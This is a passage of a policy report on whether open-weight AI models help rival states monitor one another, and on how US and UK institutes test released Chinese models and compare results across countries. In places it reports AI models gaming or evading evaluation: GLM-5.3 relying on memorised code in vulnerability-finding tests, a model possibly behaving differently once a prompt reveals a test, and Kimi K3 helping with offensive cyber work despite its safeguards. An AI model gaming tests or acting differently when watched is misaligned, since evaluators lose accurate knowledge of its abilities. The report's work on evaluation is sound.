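# Open-weight AI models as a means of international monitoring and confidence-building

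## Open weights, and what states under an AI agreement would need to know

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the learned numbers that determine its outputs. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai have released strong open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma are American examples, although both companies keep their most capable models closed. A rival government can run an open-weight model on its own computers without anyone's permission and study it for as long as it likes. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, studied DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the most capable models.

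Governments negotiating over AI want to know what the other side has, and they can examine published models without asking. How much that helps depends on what the weights contain and on what an agreement would require its parties to find out.

### What weights are

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It does this through a long series of multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. The model's architecture fixes the order of these operations, and the weights are the numbers used in them. The weights start out random, and training changes them a little at a time until the model's predictions fit the training text. Post-training changes them again to add skills or shape behaviour.

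If *x* is the text so far, *y* a possible continuation and θ the full set of weights, a language model computes *p*θ(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given *x*. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). The company announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). Outsiders therefore knew about the model for eleven days before they could examine its weights.

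### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

With a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay on the company's servers or those of a cloud provider it trusts, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. At the other extreme, the developer of a fully open-source model publishes the weights along with the training data and code used to produce them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) places open-weight models between the two, since their developers publish the weights but not the method used to produce them.

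People often use "open" for both public kinds, but the difference between them is large for an inspector. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, told the institute that publishing weights alone amounts to "open distribution". The user can run the model but cannot see what went into it or why it behaves as it does. He wants developers to release the training data too, or at least an account of it that outsiders can audit. Few leading developers in either country do so.

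### What each kind of access allows

An examiner with hosted access sends questions and reads the answers, which researchers call black-box access. To learn how often a model behaves in some way, she has to ask many times and count, which is slow for rare behaviour. If a model does something once in 10,000 answers, she needs about 30,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

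Some hosts also return the probability of each token, which *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) calls grey-box access. The examiner can then multiply the token probabilities to get the chance of a particular answer without repeated sampling, though behaviour that can be worded in many ways still requires sampling. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access can also include access to some internal states and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the examiner's own data.

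White-box access removes the limits. The examiner can read every activation, the intermediate values the network computes on the way to an answer. She can compute gradients, which show how a small change in any weight would change the output. She can also retrain the model as she likes, for instance to stop it refusing questions, and then test what information it can provide. Anyone who downloads the weights and has enough computing power can do all this.

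Access to the weights still leaves out a good deal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data, source code, internal documents and logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, because the weights don't include them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines "white-box" access more strictly, requiring the training data and configuration as well as the weights. A foreign laboratory that had only downloaded the weights would not meet that definition.

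*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* cautions that a network's internals are hard to interpret even when they are visible. For now, the more dependable benefit of open weights may be the control they give an examiner. She can run the same fixed model as often as she wants, without the developer watching, and nobody can withdraw her copy.

Access to closed models, by contrast, can be withdrawn. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites pre-deployment tests by government institutes as examples of deeper access, so Brookings goes too far in writing that only people inside the companies examine the inner workings of closed models. But *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that such access depends on the developer's discretion, and events in 2026 showed that a government may also have a say. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, press reports in September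 said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Britain's AI minister announced in October that testing of the latest generation was under way, and added that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Who examines the models

Two government bodies do much of the public testing. The American one began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its evaluations of Chinese models from the spring and summer of 2026 carry the name CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for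 Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate covers the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, and possible backdoors and foreign influence in the adversary systems. The mandate also includes securing US dominance of international standards. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept such a body as a neutral inspector, even if its measurements were sound.

Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before and after release. It moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, under reforms set out in July 2026 in that department's *Machinery of Government changes*. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put its budget at almost $90 million a year, against $15 million for CAISSI. They find no Chinese equivalent, because several ministries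 and agencies share AI supervision there and none has a specialised mandate like CAISSI's. Countries therefore differ greatly in their capacity to examine open weights, even though they all get the same file.

### Monitoring, verification and confidence-building

Arms control has separate terms for three activities that discussions of AI often treat as one. Monitoring means collecting information about what another party has built or is doing. Photographing missile silos from a satellite is monitoring, whether or not a treaty limits the silos.

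Verification is a judgement, based on such information, about whether a party keeps a specific commitment. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies whether states comply with their nuclear non-proliferation obligations. It reports apparent breaches, chiefly to the UN Security Council, and leaves enforcement to others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the agency's framework as the starting point for its own.

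A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misreading or conflict without proving compliance. The classic example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported before the Beijing summit in May that American and Chinese officials had explored a similar emergency line for AI. By October the two governments had apparently agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lee and Hedlin expect binding and verifiable agreements to take much longer. They add that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, so Washington might have little to report to Beijing.

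Testing a published model is a form of monitoring that requires no report from the other side. It becomes verification only when there is a commitment precise enough for a test result to show a breach. A state might also find the decision to publish reassuring, even if it never tests the model.

### The questions an agreement would raise

No agreement yet exists that would show what states need to find out, but Baker and colleagues list rules that one might contain, including regular risk tests, disclosure of training compute, limits on military models, and a halt to development that poses unmanageable risks. A state that wanted to check compliance with such rules would need to answer five questions.

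| Question | A rule that would raise it | What an examiner could learn from a published file |
|---|---|---|
| How capable are the best systems? | Regular tests of frontier models | The published model's abilities, and so a minimum for the developer's best |
| Does a forbidden capability exist? | A halt to work on models with unmanageable risks | Yes, if the published model has it; a negative result settles little |
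| How was a system trained? | Disclosure of training compute, limits on weapons data | Part of the answer, by inference |
| What is being built now? | A halt to further development | Nothing direct |
| How is a system used? | Safeguards on large-scale deployment | Nothing |

Published weights can show that a forbidden capability exists in a country but can never show that it is absent, because even if no published model has the capability, an unpublished one might. For the same reason, the best published model sets a lower bound on what the country's developers can do, but no upper bound.

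Publishing a model's weights may leave a government knowing less about how the model is used. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, whoever deploys a model holds the prompts, logs and records of an AI agent's actions. If one company hosts the model, it has most of those records and its government can demand them, but once copies run on private machines in many countries, no single party has most of them.

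### The case for starting with open models

The most direct argument in this field against secrecy between rivals came in June 2026, a few weeks after the Beijing summit, in The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*. Kristy Loke, a research fellow who works on Chinese AI governance, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, argue there that researchers anywhere in the world can inspect an open-weight model and check it against a standard. With open models, they argue, the United States and China would not need the "blind trust" or special infrastructure that closed models would require.

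Loke and Casper base their political argument on shared interest. The US AI Action Plan endorses open models, China has made them part of its industrial strategy, and a disaster involving one would bring a backlash in both countries. Both countries have also begun to examine the risks. In the US, CAISI tests DeepSeek's models, and a think tank affiliated with the Chinese government has evaluated 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other dangers. Loke and Casper propose starting with a joint technical working group, which could lead to common standards for high-risk open models and perhaps later to red lines for closed ones. They acknowledge that either government might use safety standards to harm the other's industry.

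According to Baker and colleagues, much of the difficulty in verifying rules on AI lies in establishing which models, data and code a party used, in order to test them. For closed systems they consider security features inside chips, taps on data-centre networks, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and espionage, but they warn that many of these technologies do not yet exist or lack serious testing. Publishing a model's weights removes the problem of identifying the model, because both governments can confirm that they hold the same file and run the same tests on it. They must still agree on a test that measures the right thing, which is itself hard.

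Even with open models, states can easily check only rules about the finished model. If two states agree that no open release may give a novice working instructions for a pathogen, each can test the other's models. But if they agree that developers must run safety tests before release, or must leave certain data out of training, they cannot tell from the weights alone whether a developer complied.

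Even if rules for open models are easy to check, the evidence does not show that open models make a country's AI programme visible, and Loke and Casper do not claim that they do. The verification scheme of Baker and colleagues requires confirming that declared models and outputs came about as claimed, that they have the required properties, that the use of known data centres is accounted for, and that no hidden data centres exist. Publishing models helps mainly with checking the properties of those models. A country could publish a dozen excellent models while training something quite different elsewhere.

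Baker and colleagues also explain why testing public AI products through a website or programming interface is inadequate. Having the weights fixes only some of the problems. A dishonest host might recognise a tester by her network address and serve her a better-behaved model. The host can't do this if she runs the model herself, but the model might still behave differently when the wording of a prompt reveals a test. She may also want to know the model's training history, and the weights contain only traces of it. Nor will published weights reveal a disinformation operation or a dangerous internal experiment that uses an unpublished model.

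The main objection to relying on open weights, even for the modest purpose that Loke and Casper have in mind, is that publication cannot be undone. By the time an institute finds a dangerous capability in a released model, copies have already spread. Publication also lets everyone use the model's dangerous capabilities as well as learn about them. When CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

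## How a foreign institute measures a released model's capability

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished evaluating it on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a fairly full account of how the institute works. The institute obtains the model, installs it on its own computers, chooses the tests, and decides which tools and how much computing the model may use. It then runs the tests, scores the answers, combines the scores into one number and publishes the result. A choice at any of these steps can change the result, sometimes by months of apparent progress.

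### Getting the model to run properly

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It did not use Z.ai's service or any other company's because the results might differ, especially on security and safeguards. A host can add filters or instructions that the tester never sees.

A tester who has the model's file must still choose which version to run. Z.ai's full version stores each weight as a 16-bit number. CAISI ran a compressed version with 8 bits per weight because Z.ai seemed to use it for its own customers. This compression halves the memory a model needs but can make it less accurate. Memory is an obstacle for a small institute. At 8 bits each, the 2.8 trillion weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 would alone fill about 20 Nvidia H200 chips.

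A tester could mistake the poor answers of a badly configured model for a lack of ability, so CAISI repeated some of the developers' own tests as a check. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reproduced the company's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced a mathematics result as well, which also showed that the compression had done little harm. GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics problems were 5 to 10 per cent lower when CAISI left out the prompt that Z.ai supplies to specify how answers should be laid out.

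### Public and private tests

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They covered cyber operations, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Most were public, so anyone with the model can repeat those tests. But the developer may have trained the model on the public tasks, and even on the answers.

Irregular, an AI security company, tested whether GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, could find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised played a part in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some of those runs, the memorised code only supported a finding the model had already reached, so they shouldn't all be discounted. But the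 success rate probably overstates how well the model would do on unfamiliar code. Cutting off its internet access doesn't stop it from using memorised code, because that code is in the weights.

Private tests reduce the problem. CAISI wrote its own, PortBench, in which the model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language. The score is the share of hidden test cases that the new program passes. CAISI also used the ARC Prize Foundation's semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set, which consists of unpublished abstract puzzles and is called "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them.

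An institute that has the weights can run private tests itself, without revealing the questions to the developer by sending them to its server. The institute can then keep using the same questions for years.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the two kinds of test the British institute uses for cyber capability. Narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as reverse engineering or cryptography. The institute used 70 of them to compare models over time, ranging in difficulty from 18 that a data analyst might manage to 8 that require ten or more years' experience. Cyber ranges are simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Nobody defends the network, and the model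 isn't penalised for setting off alarms, so success there is little evidence that it could break into a well-defended company.

### Tools, budgets and scoring

In the software and cyber tests, the model works as an agent. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, lets it run commands, returns the results and prompts it for its next action. CAISI used a standard scaffold from Inspect, UK AISI's testing toolkit, for most of these tests.

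The tester must also decide when to stop. CAISI allowed a million "weighted tokens" per task on PortBench and on its main cyber benchmark. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token fed to it, including repeats, adds another 0.02. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads 500,000 new ones, and the scaffold feeds it 10 million in all because it resends the conversation at every step. The total is 300,000 + 115,000 + 200,000, or 615,000 weighted tokens.

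An evaluation can underestimate a model if it allows the model too few tokens. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks its prompt, scaffold and budget are the likely reasons. UK AISI checked whether the budget affected its results on narrow tasks. It first allowed each model five attempts at 2.5 million tokens each, then repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task. The open models still matched the same closed models. However, UK AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance, and expects that it slightly underestimated them.

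UK AISI estimated from the developers' advertised prices that one long run on a cyber range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A government that can't afford the hardware could therefore run these tests through a hosting company, though it would have to trust the company's set-up.

The same benchmark can yield very different figures depending on how it is scored. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and asks it to build the most powerful attack it can from each. CAISI gives partial credit for each of 16 milestones the model reaches, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent. Anthropic counted only complete attacks. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*,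 reports that by Anthropic's count Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts, or 14 per cent, while GLM-5.3 had 50 successes. Comparing CAISI's figure for Mythos Preview with Anthropic's figure for GLM-5.3 would therefore suggest a huge gap between the models, although Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, found almost none.

### One score from many tests

To compare models across benchmarks, CAISI borrows from Item Response Theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an unknown ability θ*i*, and each task *j* an unknown difficulty δ*j*. The chance that the model solves the task is

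*p*ij = σ(θ*i* − δ*j*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Because every task is on the same scale, models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. For the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI fitted 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including old ones that are no longer run on current models.

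The odds of success are the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it. In this model they equal e^(θ*i* − δ*j*). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out when one divides their odds, and only the difference in ability remains. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds, as in chess ratings. A lead of *D* points therefore multiplies the odds of solving any given task by

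10^(*D*/400).

A lead of 200 points multiplies the odds of success by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. If the weaker model has a 50 per cent chance at some task, its odds are 1 to 1 and the stronger model's are 3.2 to 1, which gives the stronger model a chance of 3.2/4.2, or about 76 per cent. The same lead would raise a 5 per cent chance to 14 per cent and a 90 per cent chance to 97 per cent.

V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so its lead over V4 Pro is almost exactly the 200 points in the example. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, and its 460-point lead multiplies the odds of success by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

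Those predictions assume that a single ability accounts for performance on every task, which is only roughly true. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one of the mathematics contests, but on CAISI's cyber benchmark GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent and V4 Pro an estimated 32. The overall score also depends on how CAISI weights its tests, which is equally across domains and equally across the benchmarks within each domain. CAISI tested V4 Pro on three mathematics contests but only one abstract reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, so ARC-AGI-2 counts for as much as the three contests together. Someone who cared mostly about mathematics or mostly about hacking would rank the models differently.

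### From a score to a lag in months

Governments tend to ask how far behind a rival is in time, so the institutes convert scores into months. The simplest method is to find the closed model with the most similar score and take the difference between the two release dates. CAISI also fits a straight line to the scores of leading American models, plotted by release date. A model counts as leading if it beat every earlier American model. The lag is the time between the date when the line reaches the Chinese model's score and that model's release.

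If the American line rises by *r* points a month and a model is *D* points below it, the lag is *D*/*r* months. A 400-point gap is therefore a lag of eight months if the line rises by 50 points a month, but only five months if it rises by 80. The lag can shorten even when the gap in ability stays the same.

CAISI put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. It found GLM-5.2, released two months after V4 Pro, similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber ability. UK AISI used only cyber tests and concluded that both Chinese models were four to seven months behind closed ones. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

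CAISI published its finding on GLM-5.3 on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, reports that CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI estimated that the model was around four months behind, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* in The Straits Times. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index from the research organisation Epoch AI.

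| Open model | Tester | Tests | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Cyber range | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
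| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Cyber range | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Cyber | Not stated | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch's cyber index | Not stated | 6 to 7 months |

The British and American institutes used largely different tasks, and both found GLM-5.2 about as good at cyber work as Opus 4.6. However, GLM-5.2 did worse than Opus 4.6 on the cyber range run by the British institute, UK AISI, where it matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The institute gives the range result less weight because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

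V4 Pro fits UK AISI's headline range less well. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier and which was not a leading cyber model even then. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the leading models on that test.

The table does not show that Chinese developers gained two months on the Americans between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, because some of the apparent gain may come from the change of tests. CAISI left abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, out of the GLM-5.2 evaluation. On PortBench, the two models' scores were too close to separate, at 42 and 44 per cent.

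Measuring a lag also requires a good measurement of the leading models, whose weights are closed. For its capability tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI compared the model with special versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, in which the outer safeguards were off so that they wouldn't block cyber tasks. Because GLM-5.2's weights are open, a Chinese institute could run it just as CAISI did, but it would probably have to test the public versions of the American models, with their safeguards on. It would then underestimate the American models on cyber tasks and report a smaller lag.

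### Publishing the result

A measurement helps other governments only once they can read it, and sharing the results may take longer than the tests. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. CAISI has since become quicker at releasing results. It published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, nine days after completing it and a month after the model's release.

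The former official also complains that UK AISI's extensive published work covered only American systems until 2026. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a separate British assessment.

### Kimi K3: a test before the weights came out

The two institutes published that assessment, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI released the weights. K3 is therefore a rough test of what the weights add.

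In the institutes' tests, K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 for GLM-5.2. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker take over the target. The most capable closed models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

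These samples are small. Zero successes in 41 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent, and one completed attack in ten with a rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to 45 per cent. Two closed models finished the range in six and seven out of ten attempts, which looks far better, but with so few runs the average number of steps is a more reliable comparison.

CAISI had put GLM-5.2 through nine capability benchmarks, and had also tested whether attackers could hijack it and how well it refused harmful requests. For K3, UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They did not explain the specifics, but Moonshot was short of computing power. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed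 its capacity.

As a result, K3's aggregate cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of cyber work. The institutes therefore gave K3 a wider margin of error, but that margin covers only chance variation within the test, not the possibility that K3 is unusually good or bad at attacking Chrome compared with other cyber work. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, updated the page on 12 August, over two weeks after the weights came out, and the score still came from that one benchmark.

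Another reason for caution about small differences is that two reports give the same model different scores. The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent on ExploitBench, but CAISI's own report, from the same month, gives 21.4 per cent with a standard error of 0.9. Neither document explains the 2.6-point difference, which is about a third of K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2.

CAISI ran its full set of tests on the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, without having the weights, because the companies cooperated and had enough capacity. The missing weights therefore do not explain all of K3's problems. If the host is willing, an institute can measure capability about as well through a hosted service as from a downloaded file. The weights matter most when the host is unwilling, overloaded or in a rival country. Once Moonshot had released K3's weights, any institute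 with enough chips could run every test it had, and UK AISI had already said that it would test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro.

If a model is tested before its weights are released, a dangerous result can still persuade the developer to withhold them. Z.ai left time for such testing in August, when it announced GLM-5.3 but delayed the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

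### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI tested the same weights and found the model level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

CAISI's table of scores shows where most of the difference comes from. On four of the nine benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science, V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6. On GPQA-Diamond it was one point lower and on SWE-Bench Verified five. The large gaps were on the other three:

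| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Can outsiders rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 46% | 32% (estimated) | Yes |
| PortBench (software) | 60% | 44% | No |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 63% | 46% | Only with the ARC Prize Foundation's help |

None of the three appears in DeepSeek's technical report. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks it reported, while CAISI says it committed to its own set before seeing the results. That makes CAISI's selection more trustworthy, although an institute could still commit in advance to tests it expects a rival to do badly on. The pattern also fits the familiar explanation that developers tune their models to well-known public tests. Z.ai similarly placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

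The dispute about the trend is less clear. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap between the two countries, and contrasted it with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, which shows a roughly constant gap. It added that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI does belong to a government competing with China, and according to NIST, the White House's AI Action Plan directs the institute to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. But in its text, CAISI wrote only that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months.

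Findings of a widening gap and a steady one can both be right, because a country that stays eight months behind falls further behind in points if American progress speeds up. Artificial Analysis also averages benchmark scores, whereas CAISI measures odds, so on CAISI's scale a rise from 90 to 97 per cent on a task counts for as much as a rise from 50 to 76. A gap of a few percentage points near the top of a benchmark can therefore be large on that scale.

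Anyone with V4 Pro's weights and enough chips can check part of CAISI's evaluation. They can rerun the seven public benchmarks, including the hacking puzzles, where CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a sample of the tasks, and raise the token budget or change the scaffold to see whether V4 Pro catches up. They can also fit their own aggregate score and leave out one domain at a time to see how much the estimated eight-month lag changes. A Chinese institute could do all this without asking the US government for permission, and if its results on the public tests differed, CAISI would have to explain why.

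Rerunning tests can't settle how much abstract reasoning should count relative to mathematics, because that depends on what the reader wants to know. Outsiders also can't recalculate CAISI's exact scores from its reports, because the reports give averages for each benchmark and the fit requires results for each task. They have to trust CAISI's PortBench results, because the institute can't publish the questions without letting developers train on them. But it has promised a detailed description of the test, which others could use to build a similar one.

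## Testing the same model in several countries

When two governments dispute a test of a hosted model, each can suspect that the host served the other a different version. With published weights, they can rule this out in minutes. Each government runs its copy through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash (256 binary digits for SHA-256, a common function). Changing one digit of one weight changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the two governments' hashes match, they hold the same weights.

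The hash also shows whether anyone has altered a copy of the model. China bans Hugging Face, as Loke and Casper point out in The Wire China, so a Chinese institute may have to download an American model from someone else's mirror. The two sides should also hash the small files that come with the weights, such as the one that splits text into tokens, because changing those files can change the model's answers too. A compressed version is a different file with its own hash, so an institute that tested GLM-5.2 at 16 bits per weight would not be using the same file as CAISI, which tested it at 8.

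Once two rival countries have the same model weights, each can rerun a disputed test on its own machines without revealing its private test questions. But the more questions one country keeps secret, the fewer of its results the other can check.

### The network of safety institutes

The best evidence on whether the same weights lead to the same results comes from countries that mostly trust one another. Their institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not a member of the network. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the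 members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network has published three joint exercises, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no later one.

| Exercise | Models | Who ran them |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, general benchmarks | Llama 3.1 405B (open) | US, UK, Singapore |
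| February 2025, safeguards in ten languages | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B (both open) | Singapore; Australia and Japan for one language each |
| February 2025, cyber | Mistral Large (open) | UK |
| July 2025, agents: fraud and data leaks | One open and one closed, both unnamed | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations, partly on other models |
| July 2025, agents: cyber | Two open, both unnamed | UK, EU AI Office, Australia |

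### Same weights, different scores

In the first exercise, the US, UK and Singapore institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples first, and the US and Singapore institutes used the same eight. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports scores of 96.4 per cent for the US, 94.8 for the UK and 89.9 for Singapore.

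The institutes exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to two settings: how the scoring program extracted the final answer from the model's text, and how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, which gives each of the higher scores a standard error of about half a point, so the original 6.5-point gap was far too large to be due to chance. The remaining 1.6-point gap between the British and American scores is about two standard errors of the difference, which is borderline evidence of a real difference.

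The technical teams met every week. Two rivals that published only their scores would have been unlikely to find the fault, and each might have accused the other of rigging the test.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which the passage does not answer some of the questions, the gap had a different cause. The US scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The American team told the model to reason before answering and spent time improving its instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions. If an agreement had set a limit of 80 on this test, the model would have exceeded it in the US test but not in the other two, even though no team had made a mistake. A usable limit would have to specify how much effort testers should put into raising the model's score, or refer to the best score that anyone can obtain.

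Differences in computing equipment also cause variation, though probably less. Computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if it adds from left to right, because 100.4 rounds down each time, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Different chips add in different orders, and the same chip may change its order when it handles more requests at once. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer. Such differences tend to average out over many questions, so scores are easier to reproduce than transcripts. In the 2025 language exercise, the network repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and found the results consistent enough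 to rely on single runs afterwards.

The same setting may affect models differently, even when every site uses the same value. In the July 2025 cyber tests, the institutes varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely token. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that "Model E" did worse at high temperatures, while "Model F"'s performance hardly changed. They suggest that other sampling settings explain the difference, because Model F could choose only among the 64 most likely tokens and Model E had no such limit.

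UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same exercise, reports the opposite, with Model F declining and Model E largely unaffected. One of the two documents must have the labels wrong. Both models are open-weight, so anyone with a few chips could check which document is right if the network had named the models. It withheld the names to avoid embarrassing a developer, or perhaps to keep attention on the methods, and so gave up the main advantage of open weights.

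### Disagreements over grading

Judgements about what counts as a bad answer are harder to reconcile. For the February 2025 exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts, many of them requests for help with crimes, privacy violations or copyright infringement. A language model graded the replies, and then native speakers graded them.

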